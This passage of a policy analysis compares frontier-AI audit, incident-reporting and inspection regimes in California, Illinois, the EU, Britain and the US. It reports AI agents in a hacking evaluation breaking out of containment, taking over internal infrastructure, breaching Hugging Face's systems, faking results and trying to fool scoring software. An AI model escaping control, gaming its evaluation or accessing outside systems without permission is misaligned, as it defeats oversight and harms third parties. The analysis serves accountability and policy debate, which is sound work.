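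SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

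SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their pre-release tests. If a developer announces that a model "was tested before release and found safe" and the statement is materially false, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A false statement is lawful if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Developers must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't seem to require them to use any.

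Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published documents. In February 2026, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). Anyone who reads a framework can make such a claim, but only the attorney general can sue, and the records needed to settle the matter are usually inside the company.

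New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither state requires a third-party audit.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Its engrossed version, which predates the final act, copies California's definitions almost word for word and adds a yearly audit for large developers. The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

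The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the one section of the act that covers the safety framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor would not directly check whether the developer had told the state about every incident. However, the framework has to cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can check whether staff followed it.

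The audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its models are dangerous. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model for hacking ability before release, then releases twelve models in a year and tests one of them two weeks late. The auditor would have to decide whether that was a "material" deviation and, if so, explain it and recommend improvements. If the company had promised to test only models it considered risky, the late test might not be a deviation.

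**Who may do the audit.** The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but no official has to approve the choice. The engrossed text doesn't require a waiting period before an auditor takes a job with the developer, nor does it require random assignment of auditors or repeat audits, the reforms that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", though frontier AI doesn't have any yet.

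The act gives auditors much more access than OpenAI granted voluntarily. An auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions would protect secrets, but they could make it hard for an auditor to keep evidence for a finding that the developer later disputes.

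The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report names the people who did the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest, describes their methods and the information they reviewed, and includes the lead auditor's signature. These details would therefore answer several of the questions on an audit card.

The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and it can give them a redacted version even when they request access to the report. The audit clause doesn't require the developer to provide an unredacted copy, but another clause exempts any such copy in the state's possession from freedom-of-information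 requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one.

A developer that breaks its own framework can be penalized, so a critical audit could give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and a critical audit doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model.

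A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. A developer that cared only about money might therefore lose nothing by skipping a thorough first audit, but it is more likely to buy a cheap audit and avoid both the penalty and the bad publicity. The act sets no minimum for the auditor's hours or depth of testing, and the "reasonably necessary" standard for access depends on how much work the auditor intends to do.

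### California's approved auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws on who counts as an AI auditor, a question Illinois had left open. The laws did not require developers to hire an auditor.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of the first law. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for recognising independent verification organisations, which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them. An applicant describes its qualifications and methods, and the agency considers whether it has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, for instance over poor records, misleading audit reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

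Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards. Involving the companies should make the standards more practical, though it also gives them a say in how auditors will judge them.

The second law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, creates a public registry of auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A research group that only tests a model for dangerous abilities would probably not need to register.

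Registration is much easier to get than recognition under SB 813. An auditor supplies its contact details, certifications and working procedures, and pays a fee. It must then follow stricter independence rules than those in Illinois. It can't audit its own work, which would rule out the arrangement Desai warned about. It also can't use staff who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the matter under audit.

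An earlier version of AB 1405 banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators weakened that rule. The final law bans job talks only while a person is working on the audit, so an auditor could accept an offer the day after signing the report. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead of the law's independence rules.

The audit report goes to the client, and neither law requires its publication. It must describe any gaps in the evidence or access, which helps the client's directors but not the public, unless the report is published. The verification organisations must send the legislature annual reports, but these cover the organisations' methods and funding, not their findings about developers.

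| | SB 53 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| Scope | The developer's own disclosures | Compliance with the framework and disclosure rules | Whatever the client orders |
| Auditor's access | No right of access | All materials reasonably necessary | No right of access |
| Independence | No rules for auditors | No financial interest; fee can't depend on findings | Similar fee rule; no auditing one's own work; limits on recent employees |
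| Publication | Framework and reports on new models | The same, plus the redacted audit report | Auditors' details and the state's criteria |
| Consequences | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The auditor can lose its recognition or registration |

The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, a year before California must open its registry and possibly before California has recognised any verification organisations. An Illinois developer could later choose a California-approved auditor, but the Illinois text doesn't require this.

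Virginia is at an earlier stage than both. Its HB 797 required a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition, an advocacy group, testified in favour of stronger oversight in California and advised on the Illinois bill.

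### A market for regulators, and the shield that disappeared

The idea of officially approved private auditors owes much to "regulatory markets", a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In their plan, a government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. Competition should encourage better and cheaper methods, and the government can revoke the licence of a regulator that is too lenient with its clients.

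The plan needs a government that can tell when a private regulator is failing. Otherwise companies will look for the most lenient one, as bond sellers did. The plan also needs companies to have a reason to take part. Hadfield and Clark would make participation compulsory, whereas the first version of SB 813 offered a reward.

That version would have let approved private bodies certify AI systems. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex's summary, *California Senate Bill SB813*, certification might have protected a developer from liability in lawsuits over harm the system caused. This protection would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. It would also have made a lenient certificate very valuable, and an injured person might have lost a case because a body the developer selected had approved the product.

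The shield did not become law. A later version, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, included a new state commission and two kinds of audit, one for compliance with the law and one for compliance with an "advanced safety standard". The final law has neither the commission nor the second kind of audit. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A court can count it in the developer's favour and still find the developer liable.

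This is fairer to people who have suffered harm, but it gives developers less reason to hire a verification organisation. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework, so demand will probably have to come from customers, insurers or a later law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts to advise in November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and set standards for an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Adopting both ideas would give the state the compulsory part of the Hadfield and Clark plan that SB 813 lacks.

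### Congress and the White House

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill with support from both parties, would put AI testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, backs it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called in September for a committee vote, so the bill was still at an early stage that autumn.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response to them. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

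Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to conduct audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could therefore keep its promise by giving a team of experts months of access to its training records, while another could keep the same promise by paying a business partner to review a few policies.

OpenAI counts its four assessment pilots towards the accord. Apollo's work on whether OpenAI would detect a subversive model fits the accord's promise reasonably well. Goodfire's work fits it much less well, but the accord contains no test that outsiders could use to exclude it.

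A voluntary promise can still have some effect. It gives directors something specific to ask managers about, and journalists can check whether a company has named an assessor. The accord may also have made it harder for its signatories to argue in Congress against outside audits. But a developer that quietly stopped its assessments would break no law unless it also misled people about them.

### The July breach under California's law

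SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't trigger that duty, as Goyal and colleagues observe. The definition has four parts, and the breach falls outside each for a different reason:

1. **Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.** Nobody reported either.
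2. **A catastrophic risk causes harm.** An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the acts the law has in mind, but it has to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Published accounts of the breach describe nothing on that scale.
3. **A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.** The loss of control was real, but it injured nobody.
4. **A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents were in the middle of a hacking evaluation.

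OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, so it is debatable whether the fourth exclusion covers it as a test "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI itself. A lawyer could argue that agents that faked results and tried to fool the scoring software had gone beyond what the test was meant to provoke. The lawyer would still have to prove that this deception subverted OpenAI's controls or monitoring and raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably answer that a safety law shouldn't punish developers for provoking bad behaviour in tests, since that is the purpose of testing.

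That is a good reason to exclude contained tests, in which a model misbehaves and the developer learns something, but a poor reason to exclude tests that affect another company's computers. Legislators could keep the exclusion for contained tests and require developers to report any unauthorised access to outside systems. This rule would have covered the July breach without requiring anyone to judge the agents' motives or estimate the damage.

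Even if the law had applied, the public would have learned very little from it. Counted from July 20, when OpenAI found its agents' traces, the report would have been due by August 4, two weeks after the company told the public. The report only has to include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened and whether internal use was involved. California exempts these reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymous, combined information about them, starting in 2027. Illinois has a 72-hour deadline, but it defines a reportable incident the same way and also keeps the reports confidential.

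The gap may last for some time. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large developer. The requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, though the legislature could still change it.

After the breach, an audit duty like the one in Illinois would have helped more than the reporting duty. Under both states' laws, a framework must cover the risks of internal use, including models that get around oversight. An auditor could have asked whether OpenAI's staff followed that framework when they let hacking tests continue despite the early warnings, which METR and Redwood could not assess. But a yearly audit would probably not have examined those decisions until months later, and the auditor could have found full compliance if the framework left them to the staff on duty.

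### Investigations after the event

Because there was no duty to report the breach, officials used more general powers. Fifteen states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition alleges that an experimental model operated without adequate safeguards and gained unauthorised access to several computer networks. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the model in July, but OpenAI told the outside investigators that it had not intended to release the main model in the attack. Officials working from public statements could easily get such a detail wrong.

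California went further in November and sued OpenAI. Besides the 80 alleged losses of control, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI has an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, as ITPro reported. No court has ruled on these claims.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed this to Reuters on September 30. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach.

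Lawsuits have one large advantage over voluntary audits because a court can order a company to hand over documents and make its managers answer questions under oath, which METR and Redwood could not do. If California's case goes to trial, the public may learn how OpenAI counted its incidents and whether Bonta's figure of 80 is fair. But a trial could take years, and a settlement might keep the evidence private. A lawsuit also concerns harm that has already happened, while an audit can find a weakness before anyone exploits it.

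### Objections to compulsory audits

Matt O'Shaughnessy warns that companies do the minimum when the law requires an assessment. This applies strongly to Illinois, where a developer writes the framework its auditor uses as the standard, so the easiest way to pass is to promise less. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, thinks instead that strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. Illinois has a partial safeguard, since a developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. Critics would notice if a company weakened its promises, but they would have less to go on if the first version was already weak.

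Industry's main complaint is cost. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wrote to California legislators that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were expensive, according to a 2025 analysis of AB 1405 by the California State Assembly. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue can afford a $1 million audit, but small auditors may have more reason to worry. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors had to cover that through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, enough to drive out some non-profits. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but the state could charge less and pay the rest itself.

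Companies also dislike following different rules in each state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork, but the three main laws share a template, so a frontier developer that meets the strictest version will mostly satisfy the others. For example, an incident report filed within 72 hours for Illinois would also meet California's 15-day deadline. Illinois will also accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. The White House accord seems far too vague to qualify. Differing state rules could become a more serious problem if Virginia and other states each license their own auditors, since a small audit firm might then need several approvals to audit one company.

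From January 2027, a large developer can't develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. Each day without a valid statement can cost the developer $1,000. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the engrossed text gives officials no power to refuse it on the grounds that they think a model is unsafe. California's registry is closer to licensing, but it applies to auditors instead of developers. A registered auditor that breaks the rules can lose its right to sell covered audits, after a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

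The hardest objection to answer is that weak audits could reassure the public without closely scrutinizing companies. An Illinois auditor might truthfully report that a company "substantially complied" with a framework that required very little, and many readers would take this to mean that the company's models were safe. The required details about methods and evidence will help experts who read the whole report, but most people will see only a headline or an advertisement. California requires auditors to display their registration number in all advertising for covered audits, but the state's notice that registration isn't an endorsement will be on the agency's website, where few people who see the advertising are likely to look.

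## Government inspection: the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States

A government inspector can examine an AI company's records before something goes wrong, while a court can usually order the company to open them only afterward. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information about the most capable models on the European market, test those models and fine developers that refuse. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test frontier models, but only with the developer's consent.

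### From a question to a fine

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting of the accompanying safety rules assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

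The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies and can increase the pressure in stages:

1. **Request for information (Article 91).** The AI Office asks for documents that show whether the developer is complying. It must give its reasons and a deadline. A developer that ignores the request or sends misleading answers risks a fine.
2. **Structured dialogue (Article 92).** Before asking for access to a model, the AI Office may discuss the developer's internal tests and safeguards with it. This step is optional.
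3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office can test the model if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a formal alert from its panel of scientists.
4. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the developer to comply with the law, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a developer's own promises binding.
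5. **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Illinois can seek $1 million for a first violation.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to request information as the foundation of the others, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information. But the power to evaluate models separates the Commission from the American states. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 92*, inspectors can request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

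Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, inspectors may ask for the model's weights, the servers that host it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. OpenAI's embedded assessors have much less access. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do, which would help keep their test questions secret.

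Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. The AI Office could ask for the test records and find that they don't show whether the model or a separate filter blocked the requests. It could then demand access to the model without the filter and test it with its own questions. Denying that access would itself be grounds for a fine.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but the Commission makes the choice. An expert's next appointment therefore depends on the Commission rather than the company under examination, which removes one of the main pressures on a private auditor.

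Before the Commission fines a developer, it sends its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. In an emergency, such as a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if the developer appears to have broken the law.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety questions, but its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers.

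On October 9, Virkkunen called a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss AI agents that had escaped from tests. The panel then helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, says the two companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment. For each case, they also had to say whether it affected the EU and what they had changed as a result.

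Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission needed to ask because, although developers had been reporting incidents, it had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also thought companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Complete answers would give the Commission a figure to compare with California's allegation of 80 losses of control at OpenAI, but the new procedure doesn't require the Commission to publish that figure.

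The Commission may not have authority over these incidents. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, experts therefore doubt that the law covers the July breach. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that, although the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, the act becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

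If the official is right, the Commission can investigate the breach even though most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not intended to release. But the official's argument depends on harm outside the company, so it may not cover the events of July 19, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A court may have to decide where the exemption ends, and a developer that expects to win in court has a reason to answer the Commission's questions narrowly.

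By late November, the actions the Commission had publicly described were requests for information. It had not announced a model evaluation or a fine, so the broad right of access was still untested.

### What the Code of Practice requires of outside evaluators

The AI Office can leave some of the testing to others. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the act and includes rules on outside evaluators. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

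A company that signs must have qualified, independent outsiders assess its model for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access the company must give them, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is a white-box audit in most respects, with much more access than most outside evaluators had at the end of 2025.

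Under one of two exceptions, a company needs no outside evaluator if it has shown that its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains three models together, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer can demonstrate that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little extra to do for them. This saves scarce evaluators for the most capable model, but a mistake about Opus would carry over to Sonnet and Haiku.

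A company is also excused if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. This exception could matter a great deal while so few people are qualified. A developer's short deadline and strict confidentiality terms might deter every qualified evaluator, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether the developer's efforts had been reasonable.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing them. It may not train on their questions without permission, and it may not sue them or cut off their access for what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

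Under the Code, the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, though it can delay longer in exceptional cases, for instance if publication would materially increase the risk. Transluce's announcement of its pilot with OpenAI mentions no such limit. The Code's protections for evaluators apply to models on the market, so they don't help an evaluator who discovers something about a model that only the company's staff use.

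Much more of this information reaches the AI Office than reaches the public:

| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety framework | The framework itself | A summary, if publication is needed to reduce risks |
| The report on a new model | The full report before release, with the reasons for judging the risks acceptable | A summary, on the same condition |
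| Test results | All relevant results, with at least five random samples from each test | A high-level description |
| Outside evaluators' work | Their available reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and details of the access they had | Whatever the evaluators publish |
| Plans for the model | An outline of how the company will develop it over the next six months | No comparable outline |

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes even the summaries as a significant improvement, because some companies had published no safety framework. But the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that a company can skip the summaries for a model that qualifies as similarly safe.

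The AI Office may also need more than the standard report. By the method used earlier for 3,000 clean transcripts, five clean samples are consistent with a fault in as many as 45% of a test's outputs. The samples mainly help officials understand the test, and under the Code officials can request many more. Someone in the AI Office has to notice that more are needed and have time to read them.

Staffing was a weakness of the EU's AI Office from the start. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned that if the office followed normal hiring procedures, it would lose the best candidates to Britain's AI Security Institute, which paid technical staff much more than usual for government and made recruiting trips to California.

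### Britain's institute depends on invitations

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. It has no AI law to enforce, so developers can refuse it access to their models without penalty. They give it access anyway, partly because its staff include people who used to work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and can find problems that the developers missed.

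A developer's consent can give inspectors access sooner than a law does. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners because of its hacking ability. By May, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the British institute was the only one that had tested the model directly. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models had not yet taken effect, so the case did not test the law, but it does show that expertise and a good relationship can secure access without legal powers.

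The institute published its tests of Mythos's hacking ability within six days, and the government followed up with a letter to business leaders, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. This benefited the public by giving businesses that couldn't use the model a warning to prepare and a source other than Anthropic for what it could do. The newsletter also reports the analyst Farrell's view that the arrangement still relies on developers' goodwill, and that the EU should combine British technical expertise with its own legal powers.

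The institute has influenced safeguards too. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that work with the British and American institutes on dangerous capabilities and protections against biological misuse led to concrete improvements in its systems. OpenAI had already reported in September 2025 that it gave British testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering fixes.

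This account is plausible and specific, but it comes from the company whose safeguards failed the tests. It shows that OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses, but not whether any serious ones remained when customers began to use the models. If the institute thought OpenAI's response inadequate, it could tell ministers or publish a critical report, but it couldn't order a further fix. OpenAI could also decline to give the institute its next model.

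### An American review with unpublished rules

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary and also provide for joint research on how to test models and reduce their risks.

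In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of the computer session in about half of attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. Government testers are well suited to finding flaws like these, which were easy to demonstrate and which the developer had good reason to fix. A finding that a profitable model should not be released at all would strain the arrangement much more.

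In summer 2026, the White House prepared a wider framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Semafor reported that on August 4 officials briefed a handful of companies on the framework and told them that the government would not publish it but would hold a public event that month to promote it. When Semafor asked, the White House did not explain why it would not publish the framework.

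The decision added to concern in the industry that developers who had not attended the briefing wouldn't know enough to take part. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Even a voluntary review can be hard to refuse if the government is also an important customer. Without the text, nobody outside the briefings could judge whether the framework was too weak to matter or strict enough to work as a licence.

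The public knows even less. It doesn't know which models the framework covers, what reviewers may see, what counts as a bad result, or what happens after one. There are good reasons to keep secret the questions used to test models for biological weapons risks, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which companies must submit a model and who reads the results.

### Accountable to whom?

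The European Commission can hold a developer to account by Bovens's definition, because it can demand an explanation, judge the answer and impose consequences. The British and American institutes can ask questions and reach a judgement, but they cannot impose consequences themselves. In all three cases, the developer answers to officials, and the public has to trust them to ask the right questions and act on what they learn.

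Inspectors have a strong security reason to keep findings confidential when publishing them would help someone cause harm. If they discover a sequence of prompts that makes a model explain how to alter a virus, publishing it before the developer has a fix would be reckless. Confidentiality also makes cooperation easier, because a developer is less likely to volunteer its unreleased models if it expects every fault to appear in the news. Even giving an inspector access creates some risk, and in May journalists were already asking how the Commission would keep a powerful hacking model secure.

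However, a government that wants to use a model, attract its developer's investment or stay ahead of another country may prefer to keep quiet about a bad result. It may also do the job badly, as New York City did with its hiring-audit law. Outsiders learned of that only because state auditors repeated the city's checks and published the result, which they could not have done if they hadn't known about the checks.

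Secrecy can also leave other inspectors less informed. The Commission learned of some AI incidents from the press, even though the developers were required to report to it. If the developers and victims of those incidents had told only their own governments, European officials might not have known to ask about them.

Most of the security argument against publication concerns details that inspectors could leave out. In the virus example, the public could learn that the safeguard had failed, which version was affected, when the developer fixed it, and whether the inspectors tested the fix. None of this would reveal which prompts an attacker should use. If revealing even the fault's existence would be dangerous, the inspectors could wait until the developer had fixed it.

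European law gives the Commission some room to disclose information that a developer considers secret. During formal proceedings, the Commission must normally protect business secrets, but it can require reasons for each claim of secrecy and disclose the information anyway if there is an overriding interest. The developer has a week to object, after which the Commission may issue a reasoned decision. In the embedded pilots, by contrast, OpenAI's own executives and a committee of its foundation hear disputes over redactions. However, the regulation does not require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, and members of the scientific panel have signed declarations of confidentiality.

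### Nearly 30 countries call for independent evaluation

On September 21, 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 22 political leaders backed it at first, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission. The Finnish foreign ministry later counted nearly 30 supporting countries.

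The statement calls on developers to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It urges governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also proposes that members of the United Nations explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. The statement does not define those levels and is not binding.

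The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The absence of the United States matters most for the companies in these cases because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest developers. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought it would be very hard to create an international framework before the United States had its own.

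Some of the missing countries joined a different text seven weeks later. On November 9, nine states, including Britain and France, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, outsiders could compare results from different countries, and a government that found no problems with a model would have to explain why another government did.

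The declaration doesn't say who decides which findings are sensitive. Its promise on outside evaluation is also weaker than the September statement's. Developers will support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way that is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI could sign that and still offer its assessors the same terms it offered them a week later.

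## What outsiders and employees can reveal without the developer's consent

Outsiders don't need a developer's agreement to score what it publishes, test the products it sells or listen to its staff. A developer can still obstruct them by publishing less, closing a researcher's account or dismissing an employee who talks.

### Scoring what companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a company's main model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use. A company earns a point for each question it answers publicly in enough detail.

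The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote their own reports. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled the public information, helped by an AI agent that found some documents they had missed. Two researchers independently scored every answer. They agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Each company could then dispute its draft score or clarify its disclosures, and final scores averaged almost 10 points higher than draft scores.

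One question asks whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, meaning the levels of danger at which it would delay, change or block a release. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows how OpenAI earned the point:

1. The rule requires a company to publish which harms it scores, roughly how it scores them, and what result triggers action.
2. OpenAI pointed to its safety framework. It added that an internal advisory group had found its o3 and o4-mini models below the "High" threshold in all three categories of risk that it tracks.
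3. As evidence, OpenAI quoted the models' system card.
4. The scorers decided that the documents covered all three parts of the rule and awarded the point.

OpenAI earned the point by publishing its thresholds. The scorers did not check whether the advisory group had judged the results correctly or whether the tests could have detected a dangerous ability. A company can also earn the point by disclosing that it doesn't use explicit thresholds, because the index measures openness, not caution.

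OpenAI got no point for its assessment of o3's benefits, and I think it had grounds to complain. Its evidence included a figure showing that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than an earlier model on difficult real-world tasks. The scorers replied that an assessment should use real-world tasks instead of benchmarks, although their written rule accepts "any quantitative assessment". But readers can see this problem only because the index publishes the answer, the evidence and the rule together, so it is easier to check than most audit reports.

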